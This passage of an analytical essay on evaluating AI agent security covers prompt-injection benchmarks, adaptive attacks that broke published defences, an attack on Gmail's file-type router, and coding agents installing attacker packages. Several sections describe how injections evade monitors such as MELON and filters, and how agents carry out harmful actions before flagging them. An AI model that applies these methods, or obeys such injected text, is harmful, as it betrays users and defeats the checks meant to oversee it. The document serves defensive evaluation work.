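Researchers in federated learning had earlier disputed whether laboratory attacks work in production. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful updates. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier experiments had given the attacker an unrealistically large share of the devices. They found that simple defences that use few resources made the shared model highly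 robust under conditions closer to those of production systems.

Their conclusion is about attacks meant to make the model worse in general. It doesn't settle how hard it is to plant a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents, not on their share of the training data. They studied a different kind of training, but their result is a reason for caution about any argument that relies on the attacker's share being small.

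### A weak router in Gmail

Surrounding software doesn't always protect a weak model, because in some systems that model's output determines whether the other protections run. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines an example in Gmail, studied in collaboration with the Gmail team and with its permission.

Gmail doesn't have the resources to run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment. A quick check first looks for known malware. Software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. One of the programs that identify the type is Magika, a small neural network that Google has released publicly. It reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end.

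A mistake by Magika can therefore send a malicious PDF to a scanner meant for something else. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 99% of the malicious PDFs it receives, but an attacker can get 90% of hers sent elsewhere. The scanner will then catch only about 10% of her PDFs, leaving the rest to Gmail's other checks, but testing the scanner alone would still give a catch rate of 99%.

When they began, Nasr and colleagues also had what appeared to be an exact copy of the Magika model in Gmail. They sent files through Gmail to check that its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) matched those of the public release. They could then prepare attacks on their own copy without worrying about whether the attacks would work on Gmail's. They tested seven common file formats, altering parts of each file that can change without affecting what the file does. By changing at most 13 bytes, they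 fooled the router in 90% of cases.

That 90% is the success rate against the router. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of malware that would reach an inbox, because the paper's abstract moves straight from one to the other. As a proof of concept against the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues delivered a single malicious PDF to their own account. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they also had to get it past other checks that route or block files without consulting Magika. The demonstration proves that the weakness could survive in the finished product, but it doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

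They then looked for a defence that Google could use. The obvious one was to retrain the network from a different random start and keep the new version private. Attacks built on one public copy then succeeded only 35% of the time with ten bytes changed, but an attacker who trained many surrogates of her own could regain most of her earlier success rate. Another option was to train the network on examples of the attack. This made it less accurate on ordinary files, which is a serious problem for a service that handles as much mail as Gmail. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training allowed for changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% when it allowed for fifteen.

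The chosen defence scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method. The network learns to classify the scrambled bytes, and an attacker without the key can't train a close copy. Even an attacker who trained 512 surrogate networks with other keys and could change 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put the defence into production.

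The fall from 90% to 20% is partly because the second attacker had only surrogates, while the first had the exact network that Gmail used. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the new system, or the ability to test a great many files against it, could still fool it. They also point out that the number of altered bytes is an imperfect measure of effort. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so a criminal has no reason to change only 50.

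Before the defence was added, an outsider who attacked the public version of Magika was attacking the same network that Gmail used. The public version is now only representative of Gmail's network, so testing it would overstate how easy Gmail's router is to fool.

An email assistant could have the same weakness as Gmail. If a small, cheap model decides which messages are suspicious enough to send to a thorough injection filter, an attack that fools the small model never reaches the filter. The vendor could then report an accurate figure for the filter that is a poor measure of the assistant's security.

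### One model in two harnesses

In the car and Gmail examples, the model ran inside a fixed product. Coding agents allow a cleaner experiment because the same model can run in several harnesses. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to set up a software project that a developer had just downloaded. An attacker had altered only the project's setup files. An agent that followed them would install a package from an attacker-controlled server, a package with a misleading name, or an old version of a package with a known security flaw.

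Installing a package can run its code immediately, so Bagmar and Saraf counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. The table shows results for two Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Higher numbers are better for the user.

| Model | Attack | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Package server at a local address | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
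| Opus 4.8 | Package server on the internet | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Package server at a local address | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Package server on the internet | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Altered configuration file | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Two kinds of misleading package name | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Either | Version with a known flaw | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

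The first row shows the main result. With the same model and project files, switching from Claude Code to another harness reduced detection from every run to fewer than a third. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0001). But the order reversed completely with Sonnet 4.6 and a package server on the internet, so Claude Code wasn't safer in general. A company that picked its harness from either result alone could choose the wrong one for the attack it faces.

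Bagmar and Saraf suggest that Claude Code did well in the first case because it pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to respond to warning signs. When Opus refused, it had often downloaded the package without installing it and found code inside that collected passwords and keys. They attribute Copilot CLI's success in the other case to its built-in instructions, which make models cautious about unfamiliar internet addresses. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment swapped whole harnesses, so it can't show which part of the harness made the difference.

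The local address also makes the first result a little less clear. Developers often have good reasons to run a package server on their own machine, and Bagmar and Saraf left this scenario out of a later experiment because an agent might reasonably trust such a server. In some of the attacks they count as missed, the agent may have followed a sensible default that happened to be wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison between harnesses, since both were tested with the same address.

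Some results didn't depend on the harness. None of the nine pairings of model and harness refused to install a package version with a known flaw, and all nine refused to install a package when only a program's error message suggested it. An evaluator can't know in advance which results will change with the harness.

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, found a smaller difference between harnesses. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses, with attacks hidden in emails, web pages and the files that tell an agent how to do its work. An attack counted as successful if the agent fully carried out the harmful action in at least two of three runs. The attack success rate was 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Attacks in instruction files worked more often than attacks in emails in OpenClaw (55.0% against 45.0%), but less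 often in Nanobot (50.0% against 62.5%).

These figures are weaker evidence than Wei and colleagues suggest. With only 120 cases in the benchmark, a gap of 8.6 percentage points could easily arise by chance. Also, no whole number of successes out of 120 gives 48.6%, but 35 out of 72 does. If Nanobot faced only 72 cases, 24 for each route, the reversal between emails and instruction files depends on three cases. The benchmark results are consistent with a real harness effect, but the coding-agent experiment is much better evidence for one.

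NemoClaw did no better than OpenClaw, even though it is Nvidia's locked-down version of the same software, with limits on network traffic and file access. One possible reason is that an attack could succeed on the benchmark by getting a secret into a draft email, which limits on network traffic wouldn't prevent. A company concerned only with secrets leaving its systems would need to count how often that happens instead.

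### Warnings that come too late

A harness also determines whether a model recognises a problem early enough to prevent harm. In the tests with misleading package names, agents installed the attacker's package 91 times. In 68 of those runs, the agent noticed the problem and told the user, but only after the package's code could have run.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, similarly found that agents built with toolkits from OpenAI and Google frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. This is probably because these agents request several actions at once, which leaves the model little chance to consider each one. An evaluator who read only the agent's final reply would see a refusal and count the run as safe.

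Chen and colleagues also report large differences between frameworks. Google's toolkit was the most vulnerable to attacks hidden in what the agent reads, at 55.7%. But the frameworks in their tests ran different companies' models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the model.

Developers can stop relying on the model's timing by putting an ordinary program between its decision and the action. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one that checks a package's name, source and version before Claude Code can install it. It caught ten of the eleven attacks they tried, including the package versions with known flaws that every agent had installed. It missed only the attack through an error message, which every agent had refused. They wrote the program with these attacks in mind, so the result shows that such a check can work but is weak evidence of how it would do against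 new attacks. A test of the model alone would not measure the protection the check adds to the product. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be a rule that holds any message to an outside address until the user approves it.

### Where the injection enters

The harness also determines where an outsider's text can appear in the model's input. An agent reads a description of each tool before using it and reads the tool's output afterwards. Most benchmarks put the injected text in the output. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* gave 13 models the same injected text in either the description or the output and compared the results, using AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces.

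Moving the injection had opposite effects on some models. Injections succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 8.8% of runs when they were in the tool's output and 74.6% when they were in the tool's description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order in the rankings when the injection moved. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank in one test did very little to predict its rank in the other.

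Rankings can change a lot when scores are close, however, and for most of these models the extra risk was small. The median difference between a model's rate in its worse place and its rate in the tool's output was 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for about four-fifths of the total difference across models. Testing only the output, the usual practice, is therefore adequate for many models but greatly underestimates the risk for a few.

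An evaluator may be able to find those few with less testing. The paper used results from three of the workplaces to predict which place was worse for each model, and the prediction was right for the fourth workplace 76.9% of the time. The average attack success rate was 44.0% when testing only the predicted place, compared with 37.5% when testing only the output and 46.5% when taking the worse result from both places.

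Which figure matters to the company depends on how it sets up the email assistant. A stranger's email reaches the model as the output of a tool. If the vendor writes all the tool descriptions, strangers cannot put text in them, and these results favor Gemini 3 Flash over GPT-4.1. If staff can connect add-ons from other firms, those firms write some of the descriptions, and Gemini's 74.6% becomes a serious concern.

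The same caution applies to defences built into the harness. Repeating the user's request to the model, or marking outside text as untrusted, made injections in tool outputs succeed far less often but did much less against injections in tool descriptions. A filter that also took the descriptions into account reduced both. If a vendor tested the first two defences only with malicious emails, which arrive in tool outputs, its results would overstate the protection against a malicious add-on, which can carry injections in its tool descriptions.

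## How hard the simulated attacker tries

Two evaluators can attack the same model in the same harness and get very different results because one of them tried harder. A static attack is fixed before anyone sees the defence it will face, as when a vendor replays a thousand old injections against its email assistant. In an adaptive attack, the attacker responds to the defence, rewriting each injection that fails and trying again.

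*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning it has usually meant that the attacker knows how the defence works. In security it usually means that she improves her attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. An attacker can have either advantage without the other. For example, she might have studied the company's injection filter but get only one chance to send an email, or she might know nothing about the filter but send hundreds. If the vendor says that its 1% comes from an adaptive test, the company should ask in which sense the test was adaptive.

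### Six kinds of simulated attacker

The table lists the usual stand-ins for an attacker, roughly in order of how freely they adapt.

| Simulated attacker | How it adapts | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack list | Not at all | Very little once someone has written the list | Anything not on the list, including rewordings |
| Scripted emulation | Only in ways the script's author planned | Analysts' time to write and update the script | Moves the author did not foresee |
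| Automated search | Rewrites failed attacks using the results | Up to hundreds of agent runs for each task | Weaknesses that give no sign of progress until an attack works |
| Language model trained to attack | Learns from thousands of trials | Computing time for training | Techniques it stops trying once another one works |
| Paid experts | Change their whole approach as they learn about the target | Skilled people's time | Ideas that a small team doesn't have in the time available |
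| Open competition | Hundreds of people try different ideas | Prizes, organisation and a very large number of agent runs | Goals and settings that the organisers left out |

The order is rough, since a search program that runs for a weekend may attack a system more thoroughly than an expert who has one afternoon. In scripted emulation, a program repeats the steps of a documented intrusion. This method is most common in tests of computer networks, such as the ARENA experiments.

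A fixed list of attacks takes so little compute that a vendor can run it on every new version of a product. This is a good use for it, because a version that falls to old attacks has a serious problem. Adaptive attacks take more compute because each attempt is a full run of the agent. He et al. test their finished agents with two search programs that make up to about 250 attempts per task. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report that three recent adaptive attackers take 2.9 to 14.5 GPU-seconds per attempt, including training for the two that need it. Their own attacker needs no training and takes 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt.

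### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers had already learned that static tests can make a weak defence look strong. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that fools a model, and attackers usually find one by following the gradient of the model's loss.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them made the gradient hard to use, for example by adding randomness. Standard attacks follow the gradient to find altered images that fool the classifier, so they failed even though such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

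In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published advice on evaluating defences, which included adapting the attack to the defence. That advice was hard to follow well. A 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo*. The designer of a defence may not think of the attack that breaks it, so an adaptive test by the designer is weaker evidence than one by an outsider who wants to break the defence.

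### Twelve defences that looked secure

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They write that most tests of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections used either old attack strings or general-purpose optimisation programs with little computing power. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

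They used four families of attack that share one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, runs them against the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best candidates to write the next batch. The families differ mainly in how they write that batch:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes of wording should help. They remain unreliable for text and can be very expensive. The method behind the gibberish suffixes of 2023 queries the model 512 times in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
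- Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of an attacking language model so that it becomes more likely to write the kind of text that scored well.
- Search keeps a pool of candidates and asks a language model to vary the best ones, in imitation of natural selection.
- Human attackers use their own judgment. For this family the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

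For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They checked each successful attack by hand to make sure it had fooled the defended system and not just the scoring program.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% and 98% with two methods |
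| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Testing a defense only against fixed attacks can make it look much stronger than it is, as happened with Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these defenses, but automated search raised the rate above 95% for both. The human participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

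One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request helps little against this, because the agent carries out the attacker's task as part of the user's. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* found that both kinds of defence did well against injections in tool outputs, but it used fixed injected text, so the result may not hold against an attacker who rewrites the injection.

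Knowing the defence can help an attacker a lot, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the calls probably came from an injection, and MELON raises an alarm. The attacking program still succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. When it was given a description of MELON, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

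These results prove that the defences have weaknesses, but give little indication of how much work it takes to exploit them. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Against the filters, the search program also had access to the detector's confidence score, which a stranger who emails the company normally doesn't. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks and warn against comparing one defence with another.

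A success rate above 95% therefore means that a determined search with feedback found a working attack in nearly every case, not that 95 of the next 100 malicious emails would work. The static 1% could be the better estimate for an attacker who sends one standard injection and never learns what happened. Neither rate measures how hard real attackers try. Filters that a strong attacker can defeat may still stop careless ones, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a larger defence.

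### A cheap attacker with little information

One objection to *The Attacker Moves Second* is that its attackers had too many advantages. AutoDojo tests what an attacker with fewer advantages can do. Ma and colleagues built it on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, and tried it on ten defences and five main target models.

AutoDojo's simulated attacker can't see inside the agent and doesn't know which defence it uses. It knows only the general kinds of defence that exist and whether each injection worked. It also has to write one injection that works for many users, since someone who plants text in a hotel review can't know what the next reader's agent will be doing. A language model starts from known attacks and gets only six rounds to improve on them. In each round, it looks at a ranked list of the attempts so far, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new injection.

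That was enough to find weaknesses that the static test missed. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against the filter PIGuard, but AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard in only 4.6% of cases.

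Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 0% of the time when the attack was fixed, 28% after six rounds of blind revision and 71% with the search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The tests used different set-ups, so these figures don't measure exactly how much the extra effort helped. But a buyer who saw only the 0% would badly overestimate how well the filter stops an attacker willing to revise the attack a few times.

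Static tests can also make a defence look effective when the model itself is resisting the attack. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would look excellent in that test.

Some defences did hold, and Ma and colleagues found the best protection in systems that limit what the agent can do, whatever the injected text says. ROPE, for example, allows a sensitive value, such as the account that will receive a payment, only if it can trace the value back to the user. An email assistant with a similar rule could refuse to send a file to any address that came from an incoming message. Rewording the injection, however many times, would not help the attacker because the address would still come from her message.

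The effect of these limits on ordinary tasks varied. With DRIFT, which restricts the agent to actions that fit a plan, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. ROPE and a similar system, Progent, lowered the completion rate by at most seven percentage points. A vendor that reports a low attack success rate should therefore also report how much useful work the agent still does.

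Attack success also depended on how precise the user's request was. With PIGuard in place and GPT-4o-mini as the model, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had stated exactly what to do, but in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to the outside text. A request like "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" is riskier than "Move my meeting with Anna to Friday" because an injection can pass for an ordinary item of work. A vendor that tests its email assistant only with precise requests will probably underestimate the risk.

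### Adaptive attacks that are too weak

A fixed attack can succeed more often than an adaptive one. Ma and colleagues also ran four earlier adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini, each with as many trials as AutoDojo. Against DataFilter, the best of the four succeeded only 5.7% of the time, less than half the rate of the fixed attack. With no defence, the best succeeded 23.1% of the time, while the fixed attack succeeded at least 43.3% of the time on every type of request. Even AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, partly because its rules forbid it to reuse a known injection. An evaluator should run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

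*PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues, provides another example. They attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by MetaSecAlign, using a version of the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The search succeeded on 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%), although Nasr and colleagues had broken MetaSecAlign 96% of the time. A small language model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the attacks, and the search could make at most 248 attempts per task. It broke the same Llama model on only 7 of the 40 tasks even without any defence, so its low success rate against MetaSecAlign shows little about how well the defence works.

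An earlier paper by the same team, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has the opposite problem. It tested seven defences against fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most successful attack, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

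Some of that rise may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. To save money, the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable on them. Fixed attacks would probably also have succeeded more often on those 40 cases than on the full set. The comparison supports the general finding that static tests make defences look stronger than they are, which Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also report in *PIArena*. But it probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

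### When the search finds nothing

Sometimes an adaptive attack never gets started. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) encountered this with *RAISED*, a defence that trains a model to behave the same way whether or not an injection is present. In static tests on AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by only one percentage point.

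They then tried an adaptive attack with *PISmith*, a program by Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. For most combinations of model and defence, no injection worked, so PISmith had no successes to learn from.

The arithmetic shows why. PISmith writes injections in groups and gives each one a reward r, which is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. It then compares each injection with its group:

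A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes injections with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one injection in a group of eight works, μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. The successful injection gets an A of about 2.6, the others get about −0.4, and the attacking model learns to write more like the one that worked. If all eight fail, r − μ is 0 for each, so the program can't tell an injection that nearly worked from a hopeless one.

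Dhouib and colleagues could have reported a success rate of zero under adaptive attack, but they limited their claims to static attacks because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They were right to do so, because the adaptive attack failed for much the same reason as the standard attacks on image classifiers before 2018, which got no useful direction from the gradient even though the classifiers were still vulnerable.

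The company should therefore be suspicious if a vendor says that an adaptive attack found nothing. A simple check is to run the same attack on the assistant with its defences switched off, and on a defence that other researchers have already broken. If the attack fails in these tests too, its failure against the vendor's defence means very little, but if it succeeds, that failure is better evidence that the defence works.

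### Why counting successful attacks misleads

Vendors sometimes report how many successful attacks their testers found and fixed, but a large number may include thousands of versions of the same trick.

*PIPETTE* (He et al.) examines what happens when developers train a model on the attacks they have found. It tested two attacking programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% of the tasks at least once and collected 4,282 successful injections. PISmith did better on both measures, breaking 68.75% of the tasks and collecting 7,132 successful injections.

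The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. They judged each copy by the method that succeeded most often against it. After reinforcement learning, that success rate was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model imitates good responses.

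| Model and training method | Tasks broken after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks broken after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only one of the differences is large. The Llama results are also a poor test of whether a bigger collection helps, because the two Llama collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks). The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen model. The experiment shows that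 a larger collection can fail to give a better defence, but it is weaker evidence that this usually happens.

He and colleagues think the attacking programs got stuck repeating tricks that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, because they earned a reward each time. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program could satisfy its variety features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on these attacks may learn to resist one trick in thousands of wordings but remain vulnerable to other tricks.

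To test this explanation, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies and scored how well those strategies explained injections from another source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped improving early in its run, even though PISmith kept finding successful attacks.

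The attacking program that He and colleagues built earns an extra reward for an attack that works in a new way. It scored about 0.60, and training on its attacks gave the strongest defence in all four cases. It also produced the largest collections, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so having many attacks isn't a problem if they are varied enough. The team doesn't claim that lack of variety fully explains the results, and hasn't compared the language model's scoring with human judgments.

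Damianakis and Psounis also argue that an attack success rate measures how often a system breaks, but not in how many ways. They cite an experiment with a testing system called ASPIRE, in which a search that only refined known successes had a higher success rate than one that only explored new ideas (45.5% against 40.0%), but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities compared with 81. A developer who wanted to fix the system would learn far more from the exploring search.

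Their argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a system survives an attacker who uses only technique c. An attacker who may use any technique can always choose the one that works best, so the system's survival rate against her is no higher than the lowest R_c. If C is the set of all techniques and S is the set that the evaluator tried, then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C.

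An evaluator who leaves out attack techniques can make a system look more secure than it is, but never less. In Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, the model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios with 150 attempts allowed. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, which makes injected text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too. Because it didn't do so more often, the model looked at least 24 percentage points more secure than it was.

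*AutoPI* tries to prevent this by working through a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. The program writes an injection of each kind and then reworks the ones that fail. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it found successful attacks for more than 90% of the techniques, and no other attacker in the comparison exceeded 65%. The comparison favored it because Damianakis and Psounis measured variety with the same list that guided their program. The list also leaves out any technique that nobody has described yet. But an evaluator who reports results by technique shows the buyer which ones the test covered.

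### Experts and open competitions

People are still better than programs at finding new techniques. On a selected set of scenarios and defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. Even so, the result shows that a vendor can't rely on automated search alone to find every weakness.

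A small expert team can also write much stronger attacks than those in a standard benchmark. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is its name for prompt injection through the data an agent reads. The institute used AgentDojo to test an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with specialists from the British AI Safety Institute to write new attacks for the same agent in the same test environment, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

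The institute also found that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times instead of once. This exercise came months before *The Attacker Moves Second*, so evaluators already had good reason in early 2025 to distrust low scores on AgentDojo's standard attacks.

Competitions bring in far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, July 2025) describes a large public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, which is only about 3%. But when the researchers turned successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all of them broke the rules on most of the targeted behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

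More participants don't always produce more varied attacks. People competing for prizes have a reason to reuse whatever works, as does a program rewarded for each success. One participant in the later Gray Swan competition did this dozens of times. The organisers also choose the goals and settings, so results from a competition about leaked files are weak evidence of whether an assistant would delete an important message.

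Attacks from a competition stop being adaptive once someone collects them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) is a dataset from a public challenge in which people adapted their injections to the defences of a simulated email assistant. It matches the company's product unusually well. But a vendor that replays these attacks against its own assistant is running a static test, and the assistant's developers may already have trained the model on the dataset.

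## How real attackers differ from simulated ones

A simulated attacker can be very strong without resembling anyone who will attack the real system. Suppose testers use a month of computing time to search for a sentence that makes a company's email assistant forward a confidential file. A fraudster who wants the company's money might never look for such a sentence, because she can phone the accounts department and pretend to be a supplier. The testers would learn how hard the assistant is to fool, but not how likely the company is to lose money.

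The table compares a typical simulated attacker with a criminal who attacks for profit.

| | Simulated attacker | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One that the tester chose, such as a forbidden tool call | Money, by whatever route |
| Knowledge | Often the defence's design, sometimes the model's weights | What is public, and what she can guess |
| Access | Many attempts, with the result of each | Often one message and no reply, unless she buys the product |
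| Cost | Computing time and number of attempts | Her own time, her tools and the risk of arrest |
| Patience | Until the testing budget runs out | Until an easier victim turns up |
| Non-AI routes | Usually against the rules | Often her first choice |

Most of these differences favour the simulated attacker, so a test can overstate the danger. But a criminal can also use ordinary fraud and software flaws, and a test that leaves these out can understate the danger. Real attackers also include spy agencies, which may be more patient than any tester, and disgruntled employees, who may already have access to the mailbox.

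### Evidence from security companies

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument that the attackers simulated in research are unrealistic. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which anyone used adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used tricks that security experts have known for decades.

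The sample is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because it contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attacker's page that the detector confidently marked as safe would have been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Facebook's spam filter shows why gradients may be of little use to attackers. The filter has four layers, and the top ones block large-scale attacks, such as sending many variations to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer stopped her.

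The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method, but researchers who judge attacks by the number of queries would consider it worse.

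Researchers rarely measure how much money or how much of people's time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, which asked how much access their systems gave to outsiders. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could submit inputs and see the results, and a quarter (25.1%) said outsiders had no access. Another quarter skipped at least one of the questions about access.

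The access that respondents reported limits which attacks are possible. An attacker who wants to calculate gradients on the real model has to be able to inspect it, but only 4.1% of respondents had a system that outsiders could both inspect and send inputs to. The share was 34.6% for systems that outsiders could send inputs to, whether or not they could inspect the model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker", although each of the six kinds of attack they studied was possible on some respondents' systems.

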